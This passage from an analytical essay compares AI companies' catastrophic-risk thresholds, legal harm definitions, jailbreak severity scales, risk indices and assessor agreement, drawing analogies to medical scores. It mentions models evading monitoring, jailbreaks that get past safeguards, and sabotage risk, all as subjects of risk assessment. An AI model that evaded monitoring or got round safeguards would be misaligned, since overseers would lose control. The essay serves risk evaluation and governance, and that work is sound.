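| Threshold | Ability or harm | Baseline in the wording | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, OpenAI | Ability | None | The model without safeguards, and a meaning for "hardened" |
| Cyber, Google | Harm | A world without generative AI | Estimates of attackers' behaviour and victims' losses |
| Known weapons, Anthropic | Ability | None | An uplift study |
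| Known weapons, OpenAI | Ability | Tools of 2021 | An uplift study with old tools for comparison |
| New weapons, Anthropic | Ability | Best AI models of 2023 | Rare specialists and dangerous tests |
| New weapons, OpenAI | Ability | None | Experts and dangerous tests |
| AI research, Anthropic | Ability or speed | Its own staff, and the fastest past progress | Company records, though public models give a clue to speed |
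| AI research, OpenAI | Ability or speed | 2024 | Company records, though public models give a clue to speed |

Google's other critical levels combine ability and harm. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the smallest set of abilities that would be enough to cause that harm. This links each tier to its purpose more clearly than a list of skills would, but anyone checking a tier has to accept Google's account of how the harm would happen.

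Anthropic requires at least one external reviewer to examine a risk report if the report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. But Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold, so wrongly placing a model below it would also remove the review requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, which reduces this problem.

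### Harm definitions in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the harm that developers must guard against. Anterola and colleagues summarize both laws as covering risks that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are much lower than those in the companies' voluntary policies.

| Document | Harm |
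|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
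| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, new weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

An attack that killed 200 people and cost $2 billion would be a catastrophe under both state laws. It would fall far short of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe harm, and even further short of a pandemic that killed millions. So "catastrophic" and "severe" can't serve as shared units, even when two companies use the same word. OpenAI's compliance document also differs slightly from the statutes as Anterola and colleagues describe them, because its threshold of 50 counts only deaths, not serious injuries. An incident with 30 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet the legal test but not OpenAI's threshold.

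The laws set a common level of harm but let companies define the tiers. According to Anthropic, SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In the terms of a medical severity score, California has defined the outcome but not the items to score, the points for each item or the cut-offs between tiers.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify, and to explain how these guide their decisions about what is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But each company writes its own thresholds. METR (2025) has released a free template, based mainly on the Code, with sample language and a section on risk tiers. If many developers used it, their documents could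 become easier to compare, even without an official scale. However, METR does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not recommend it if regulations did not require such a document.

The top two tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons in OpenAI's compliance framework repeat most of the wording of its voluntary High and Critical tiers, which suggests that legal and voluntary tiers may largely overlap. One addition is that a Tier 2 cyber model provides substantial uplift "to small organizations". High doesn't include this condition, so a model that helped only large, well-equipped groups could meet High without clearly meeting Tier 2.

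China's government has published its own guidance on grading AI risks in an appendix to version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2026). A scale that applied only to companies with published frameworks could miss Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight companies lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

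### Calls for a common scale

Researchers, politicians and some developers support shared tiers. In June 2025, Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published a memo on what a standard set of risk tiers might look like. In November 2026, the American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* and the British House of Commons report *Guardrails for growth* also called for shared tiers.

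Anterola and colleagues give the most detailed argument for a common minimum. When nobody can compare thresholds, a company can release a model quickly, with weak safeguards, and still claim to keep the same kind of promise as its competitors. This puts pressure on those competitors to relax their own rules. A common minimum would reduce that pressure, and companies could still be stricter. Anterola and colleagues also note that only nine of the twelve company policies METR surveyed in 2025 included capability thresholds, so some developers would be setting them for the first time.

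The developers make part of this argument themselves. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough, and for countries to agree on standards of evidence. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common measurements and shared ways of reporting incidents.

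On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, picks out two principles: "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each new capability threshold. He thinks this amounts to having no limits at all. His criticism seems fair for the evolving limits, since a limit that moves whenever a model approaches it would stop nobody. It is less fair for the thresholds, which could stop a release if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards.

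Downes also notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a way of measuring progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Different teams could calculate it for the same model and text and get the same result, but they can't be expected to agree on what counts as "reasonably hardened". However, perplexity measures general ability, not danger. A shared scale based on perplexity alone would be like an intensive care score based only on age, which is easy to agree on and related to risk but doesn't show what is wrong with the patient.

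### Why developers might keep their own frameworks

The main argument against a common scale is that it could lock in the wrong definitions. Anthropic wants legal standards to be flexible and lightweight so that they can change as developers learn what works, and it warns against mandating technical methods that may soon make no sense. Its own record supports this argument, since it corrected its AI-research threshold twice in four months and rewrote its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. If these thresholds had been part of an international standard, competitors and governments would have had to agree to every correction.

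Medical history also offers some support for trying several frameworks before standardizing one. The NEWS working party could compare dozens of existing early warning scores before it settled on one, while the glossary of head-injury terms that British officials issued in 1941 seems to have changed nothing. Separate AI frameworks could likewise serve as experiments. Google defines a cyber tier by harm and OpenAI defines one by ability, and comparing the two might show which approach works better.

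Readers can compare two developers' risk tiers only if someone applies both definitions to the same models and publishes the results. Hospitals with different early warning scores all recorded pulse and blood pressure, so researchers could work out one hospital's score from another's data. AI developers often rely on private tests, and they seldom give competitors the access needed to rate their models under another definition. Anthropic concedes a related drawback of flexibility, that companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

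The need for flexibility is a much stronger argument against a single mandatory set of tiers than against shared measurements. If all developers reported results from the same few tests, each could keep its own tiers, and outsiders could see where every model would fall under every framework.

### Judged as written anchors

A written anchor is a description that tells a rater what earns a particular rating. For example, the Apgar score gives two points for a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, so raters don't have to judge what counts as fast. Most AI thresholds are more like the ASA classes, which require anaesthetists to judge whether a disease is "mild" or "severe". Assessors of AI models must decide what counts as "meaningful" assistance, "significantly" helping, "many" systems and harm at "severe scale".

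The AI-research thresholds use numbers ("within a factor of 5", "1/5th the wall-clock time"), which leave less room for opinion, but those numbers apply to quantities that are hard to measure, such as the overall progress of AI. The biological and cyber thresholds are more directly connected to deaths and damage, but they depend almost entirely on adjectives.

OpenAI's compliance framework is the closest to a medical scoring key because it gives examples for every tier, but some of the examples overlap. In the lowest weapons tier, a model may provide "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters". In the middle tier, it gives the kind of accurate, detailed information a specialist would offer in person. A model that wrote a correct and very detailed laboratory procedure could fit either tier, and one of those tiers corresponds to OpenAI's High level.

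Some tiers also combine abilities that need not occur together. To reach the middle tier for loss of control, a model must work about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and be able to evade monitoring reliably. The framework has no obvious place for a model with only one of these abilities. Apgar and the Glasgow team avoided this problem by rating each sign separately. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so it may still separate the two abilities.

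A better anchor for a cyber tier might be a test on a particular network with up-to-date software and standard alarms. A model would reach the tier if it took over the network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help and for less than $5,000 in computing costs. These numbers are illustrative. Two teams testing the same model would probably agree on the result most of the time, and when they disagreed, they could find out why.

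Such an anchor would be narrow, because a model might fail on that network and succeed on a real one. It would also go out of date as software and defences improved, much as SOFA's dopamine category did when doctors switched to other drugs. Anthropic removed some numerical testing rules from its policy in 2024 because it had found that specific methods can become outdated. If the test network were public, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on it. Keeping it secret would prevent that, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever ran the test.

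## Three methods of scoring AI risk numerically

A test on one network produces one result, and combining several results into a single number requires a rule. Developers and researchers have proposed adding ratings, merging benchmark scores into an index, and multiplying estimates of attacks and losses. Doctors use all three kinds of score, but they can check them against what happened to patients.

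### The jailbreak severity scale

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. According to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 after Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for it. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could do what the jailbroken model had done. Neither side had an agreed scale for rating how serious the jailbreak was. When the model became available again, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

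A CJS level grades one flaw in a model's safeguards, not the whole model. A model can have several jailbreaks at different levels. A model that nobody has jailbroken has no level, however dangerous it would be without its safeguards.

Anthropic rates each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | 0: no further, and scoring stops | 4: expert-level output, or a big acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences |
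| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | 0: a single software flaw | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into an attack? | Much skilled work | Almost none |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Assessors add the four ratings and convert the total into a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). They can then raise the level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

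Turning a total score into a risk level requires cut-offs. *Security risk levels defined*, a page from the makers of the website software Drupal, gives an example from software security. Six ratings add up to between 0 and 25 points, and a flaw with 14 points is "moderately critical" while one with 15 is "critical".

Take two imaginary jailbreaks. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11 and 12 to 16 give levels 1 to 4. (These ranges and cut-offs are only for the example.)

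| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 2 |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |
| Level | CJS-2 | CJS-3 |

Jailbreak B gets the higher level, although only A gives attackers expert-level help. Assessors who disagree with this result can raise A's level. NEWS has an automatic rule for single extreme ratings, but on the CJS scale an assessor has to decide that the total is too low.

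The person who assigns the ratings may work for the developer. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are. Gleave leads a non-profit that tests models for developers. The ban on lowering a level does not prevent a low first rating. If a developer rated B's capability gain as 0 instead of 2, scoring would stop and B would get CJS-0 instead of CJS-3, whatever its other ratings.

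Anthropic also had a stake in the design, because the jailbreak that led to the export controls would presumably have scored low on a scale that compares jailbreaks with existing tools. The comparison is still sensible, but Anthropic's stake is a good reason for someone other than a developer to own the scale. Resilient Cyber makes this point and would prefer an independent standards body. Its author is a founding member of a competing project and admits that this makes him biased.

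In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment among the system's criteria. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

### What adding the ratings assumes

Ratings like these are ordinal, meaning they rank cases but don't measure how far apart they are. A capability gain rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding the ratings still treats every one-point step as equal.

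Suppose assessors replaced the ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The order would stay the same, and the wider steps at the top would suit Anthropic's aim that each CJS level should be several times more serious than the last. Jailbreak A would total 11 (8 + 1 + 1 + 1) and B would still total 8, so A would rank higher. The written descriptions fit both sets of numbers equally well, so only evidence about harm could show which set is better.

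Equal weights work for the Apgar score partly because a sick baby's signs tend to worsen together. A jailbreak's ratings may not rise together in the same way. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak can rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, and a researcher who finds a powerful jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, which lowers its discoverability. In the earlier example of three signs, the signs had correlations of 0.5 with one another, and the plain and ideal totals had a correlation of 0.98. If the correlations between signs were −0.25 instead, the correlation between the totals would fall to 0.84.

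One way to avoid the problem is to use the worst rating instead of the sum. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) does this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It grades an attacked agent from L0 to L6 by its most severe action. A maximum depends only on the order of the grades, so changing the spacing between them can't change which agent did worse. The drawback is that ten severe actions count the same as one, although a chain of increasingly severe actions is automatically graded L6.

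The same rule would not work for the four CJS axes, because they measure different things. A harmless jailbreak that everybody knows about would get the top level for discoverability alone.

### The Risk Index

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a Chinese project that published its first results in 2025, scores whole models. It covers 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each kind, it uses benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) to give a model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Capability benchmarks test, for example, whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. Safety benchmarks measure how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones.

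A simple formula with both properties (an illustration, not the platform's own equation) is:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 90 | 8 |
| Y | 20 | 60 | 8 |

Models X and Y tie, but they are dangerous in different ways. If a jailbreak removed all the safeguards, X's risk would rise to 80 and Y's only to 20. Rüdiger and colleagues dealt with the same problem by scoring newborns' signs and treatments separately. The closest equivalent in AI would be to publish capability and safety scores side by side.

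The platform partly does this by listing the models on what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on the list if no other model is both more capable and less safe. X and Y would both be on it, because X is more capable and Y is less safe. A third model with a capability of 70 and a safety score of 95 would not, because X is both more capable and less safe. This comparison needs no formula or weights, but it can't show which model on the list is the most dangerous.

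In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index recorded to date rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. They made up most of the frontier. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores.

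The index's points are not tied to a probability or an amount of harm, so a 50% rise in the index does not mean that the risk of a disaster rose by 50%. Results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. On one set of harmful biological questions, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the time, compared with only 15% on another set.

Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The best score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 25 to 40 during that year. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as a measure of cyber risk because it barely distinguished the best models any more. An index built on such a benchmark can even fall when risk rises. In the formula above, a model with a capability of 100 and a safety score of 90 has a risk of 10. If its successor is much more capable, the benchmark still gives it 100, and a small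 improvement in safety to 92 lowers its risk to 8.

Newer projects differ in whether they combine results into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index does not measure capability, so a weak model and a very dangerous one can get the same score if they refuse equally well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports each of its 17 benchmarks separately. For example, jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

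A single index is poorly suited to showing that the evidence is inconclusive. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into coloured zones instead. For biological and chemical risks, it reported that the yellow zone could not be ruled out for most models and that a deeper assessment would be needed to say more.

### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a number with a unit, such as dollars. For each type of attack, they calculate:

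expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences for all types of attack. An invented example with one type of attack:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
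| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $40 million | $72 million |

The model adds $32 million a year. The extra attempts alone would add $8 million and the higher success rate alone $20 million. The other $4 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often.

The last step adjusts the added harm for how the developer releases the model. Access for any paying customer has a multiplier of 1. If the developer limits access to customers it has vetted, and this reduces harmful use to 5% of that level, the added harm falls to $1.6 million. A model that anyone can download may have a multiplier above 1, because users can remove its safeguards.

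A summed scale could serve as shorthand for this calculation, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. But each extra point would have to multiply the harm by the same factor on every axis. If a point of capability gain multiplied harm by 10 and a point of discoverability only by 2, ratings of 3 and 1 would stand for 2,000 (10 × 10 × 10 × 2) and ratings of 1 and 3 for 80 (10 × 2 × 2 × 2), although both add up to 4. Anthropic needs its special rule for a capability gain of 0 because 0 points on a logarithmic scale means "multiply by 1", whereas a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm.

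The clinical counterpart to Anterola and colleagues' method is a fitted model, such as the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool. But that tool's developers took its weights from patient records, whereas Anterola and colleagues chose most of their numbers themselves.

### Why the cyber figures are illustrative

Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 would cause $67.9 billion of added harm a year if it were open to any customer. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. All their results scale with that figure, so this uncertainty alone gives a range from about $14 billion to $136 billion for the added harm.

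Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack, choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and losses that added up to that total. Many other choices would give the same total, so the match is not evidence that the individual figures are right. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, which they acknowledge is a result of how they set up the model. They cite no source for their release factors. They also treat the types of attack as separate, although a stolen password may be the first step of a ransomware attack.

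The calculation leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled half of the added harm from low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

The only firm conclusion Anterola and colleagues draw from the model is that unrestricted customer access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That is far below their full estimate, and a 0.2% increase in worldwide losses would be enough to reach it, or 1% if losses are only $100 billion. The conclusion therefore seems fairly safe for harm by attackers, but net harm could be lower or even negative if defenders gain as much from the model.

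To bring the harm below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level under open access. This estimate is much less certain, and ranges from 0.7% to 7% depending on the worldwide losses. The $1 billion is also only a rough yardstick, because California's SB 53 applies that figure to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while the earlier models they list never did.

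The method requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. This safeguard doesn't work because, with the type of interval used, the lower end is above zero after any success. For 1 success in 10, it is about 0.25%. If the lower end had to be above 1%, a model would need at least two successes in ten. Failures are also less informative than they look, since a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

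### Why there is no biological figure

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars. They concentrate on the probability of success and don't put values on the number of attempts or the harm. An attack has several stages, and its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. Language models help most with the stages that depend on information rather than on materials and practical laboratory skill.

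Most tests cover the information stages. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with some of the later stages, where the consequences could be greatest. This gap matters because the overall increase in risk also depends on the later stages. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of getting through the information stages from 20% to 80%. If the later stages together succeed once in 1,000 tries, the overall chance of success rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,250. If they succeed once in 10, it rises from 1 in 50 to 4 in 50. Success becomes four times as likely in both cases, but the absolute increase is 100 times as large in the second. An uplift study of the early stages can measure the factor of four but not the later stages' success rate.

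Treating each stage as having only one route can also make the risk look too low. If a stage has two independent routes and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

### A moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have had a high level. A jailbreak with the same result today is CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

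Mitchell (2026) points out in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that whether a jailbreak counts as a new risk depends on this shifting baseline. This helps developers choose which report to deal with first, since blocking what any scanner can do achieves little. But it does not help anyone judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because average CJS levels could fall either when safeguards improve or when other tools catch up and attackers everywhere become more capable.

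The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach. Assessors could borrow the two-equation method from intensive-care registries and rate each jailbreak twice, once against current tools and once against the tools of a fixed year.

The expected-harm model has a less obvious version of the problem. Its baseline should describe a world without AI, but the $500 billion estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI, so it probably includes some of the harm that AI causes. The Risk Index has no such baseline, so a higher score does not show that a model adds anything to the tools people already have.

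### Validation without outcome data

Predicted risks are checked against events, and rare events provide little evidence. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about 99%. Ten such years would therefore provide little evidence for one estimate over the other, even though the estimates differ by a factor of ten. The models would also have changed greatly by then.

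The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Events could prove these predictions wrong, which is an advantage over most scores. But one attack can show only whether the predictions fit that attack, not whether anyone's probability estimates were right.

Until then, researchers have to use other evidence:

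| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, such as a jailbreak reported before any known attack | Where safeguards fail | Whether anyone would have used the gap, and how much harm would have followed |
| Incidents | How often common harms occur and what they cost | Unreported cases, the risk of rare disasters, and often whether AI made the difference |
| Uplift trials | Whether a model causes people to do better at a task | How many people would attempt an attack, and whether success at the task leads to harm |
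| Capability tests | What a model can do in a controlled setting | Whether attackers would use it, and how it would do against real defences |

Incidents are the most direct of these, but reports miss most of them. The FBI received 859,532 internet crime complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. That is about 3% of the worldwide estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, although the two figures differ in year and coverage. Anterola and colleagues hope that incident reports required by California and the European Union will help replace their assumptions.

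Capability tests are the easiest of the three methods to repeat, but they measure harm least directly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that an assessment also has to consider whether attackers would adopt a model and what damage they could do with it. In the paper's tests of models as cybersecurity assistants, the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate. A Safety Score based on refusals would count that compliance as dangerous even when the answer was wrong.

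*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, is similarly cautious about exercises in which a model must break into an isolated practice system and retrieve a planted file. It calls success necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help real attackers. Success may not even be necessary, because a model that fails these exercises could still give a skilled attacker excellent advice.

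Attacks on software are frequent enough that a risk score can draw on data about them. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is in theory, with points set by judgment, much like the Apgar score. A newer score, EPSS, is closer to a fitted model. It uses over 1,400 features and records of real attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organizations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS requires.

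Developers could collect similar data for jailbreaks by recording which ones attackers use in the months after a report. If attackers used CJS-3 jailbreaks no more often than CJS-1 jailbreaks, and did no more damage with them, the scale would need new cut-offs or new axes. The comparison would have the same flaw as studies of early warning scores, because developers would fix the highest-rated jailbreaks first and so prevent the attacks that would have confirmed the rating.

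A score that works for common harms may still work poorly for rare ones. A scale that correctly ranks jailbreaks by the fraud they lead to could do badly for attacks on power grids, which involve different attackers and defences, much as SOFA did badly for COVID-19 patients.

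## Agreement between assessors of AI models

Researchers could test whether two assessors would put the same AI model in the same risk tier, even though nobody can yet compare the tiers with a record of deaths. If assessors often disagreed, the same tier on a common scale would mean different things depending on who assigned it.

### From test scores to a signature

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, describes how the company chose the model's tier. At the time, Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels. It had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could stay at Level 3 or needed the stronger safeguards of Level 4.

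| Step | What happened with Opus 4.6 | The judgment it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Three specialist teams tested several versions from different points in training, some of them without safeguards | Which tasks are a fair substitute for the real danger |
| Elicitation | On tasks that require the model to act by itself, each version had several attempts | How much effort is enough |
| Reading the results | The teams wrote a report, and the company consulted outside experts | Whether the scores amount to the ability in the threshold |
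| Internal critique | A separate team criticized the report | Which objections matter |
| Sign-off | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive chose the tier | What to do when the evidence is mixed |
| Outside review | METR began examining the argument about AI research a month after release | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

Anthropic removed one judgment by counting the best score any version achieved. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat the first two steps and could read the report if the company shared it. The sign-off is much harder to repeat because it depends on how two particular people weigh the evidence.

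Other companies give their leaders similar discretion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' support.

### Could it do a junior researcher's job?

The hardest decision about Opus 4.6 concerned AI research. A model crossed the threshold then in force if it could do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had chosen some easier tasks to screen out models that were clearly below the threshold. A model that did well on them needed a closer look.

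Claude Opus 4.5 had already come close to the limits of this screen in November 2025. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold and released it at Level 3, but *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes the company as saying that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

That decision drew partly on a staff survey, which counted as evidence that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold if most respondents thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Under this rule, two in five respondents could believe the model had crossed the threshold without changing the result. The median estimate was that the model made respondents twice as productive, but the mean estimate was more than three times, so a rule that used the mean would have given the opposite result.

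Opus 4.6 scored at about the level where the screen stops being useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on another survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how that survey worked.

Sixteen employees answered. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Anthropic then contacted the five who chose higher answers and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

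That was not quite accurate. METR (2026) objected in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no usable answer.

The first answers are the closest this survey comes to independent ratings. If we treat the five as one group, 65 of the 120 possible pairs of respondents (54%) agreed in those answers. After the follow-up, everyone with a usable answer agreed, but by then the company had discussed the question with some of them.

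Following up only the higher answers can also bias the result. Suppose one in five people would change their answer, whether high or low, if a colleague asked about it. Questioning only the five people who gave higher answers would leave four higher answers. Questioning all 16 would also lead about two of the other 11 to switch to a higher answer, for a total of about six. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

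The answer options are a bigger problem, because someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who thought the chance was 1%. Fifteen such answers could mean that the risk is very low or that it is close to 50%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its introduction described staff's answers as a main input to the Level 4 decision, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. A nurse might similarly report fewer signs of shock if the chart listed them under "signs of shock we don't expect to find."

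The same employees, or at least colleagues at the same company, disagreed widely about how much the model helped them. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes estimated productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 employees gave a figure and only one answered 700%, leaving out that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

Some of this spread is probably real, since a model can help one researcher more than another. But the mean for Opus 4.6 was lower than for Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 was more capable in almost all of Anthropic's tests, so the averages seem to depend heavily on who answers. METR was sceptical because its own trials with software developers had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI changes their work.

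### The right tier for the wrong reasons

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. What largely persuaded METR was its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

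The months of public use came after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have considered them in its February decision. A simple count of matching tiers would show perfect agreement, even though the two assessors reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

METR also questioned whether the threshold measured the right ability. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. Sixteen raters could correctly agree that such a model can't replace a researcher and still miss this danger. Anthropic's current definition partly addresses the problem by also counting the speed of progress.

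Anthropic didn't want its compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments", so it promised to write a sabotage risk report that met the higher threshold's standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. In the report for Opus 4.6, it concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

This is a sensible way to deal with unreliable ratings, because putting a borderline model in the lower tier does less harm if the developer already does what the higher tier requires. It was only a partial solution here, because the report met one requirement of the higher tier while the model stayed at Level 3.

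### A factor of two

The clearest published case of two assessors reading one threshold differently came in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

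*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Publicly, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI but said it had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. Privately, its best estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

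The two assessors gave nearly the same estimate but disagreed about how to report it. The estimate falls almost exactly on the cut-off, where reporting only a yes or no leaves out most of what they know. Ward nurses have the same difficulty with a patient who is one point short of an urgent response, but they can score the patient again in an hour.

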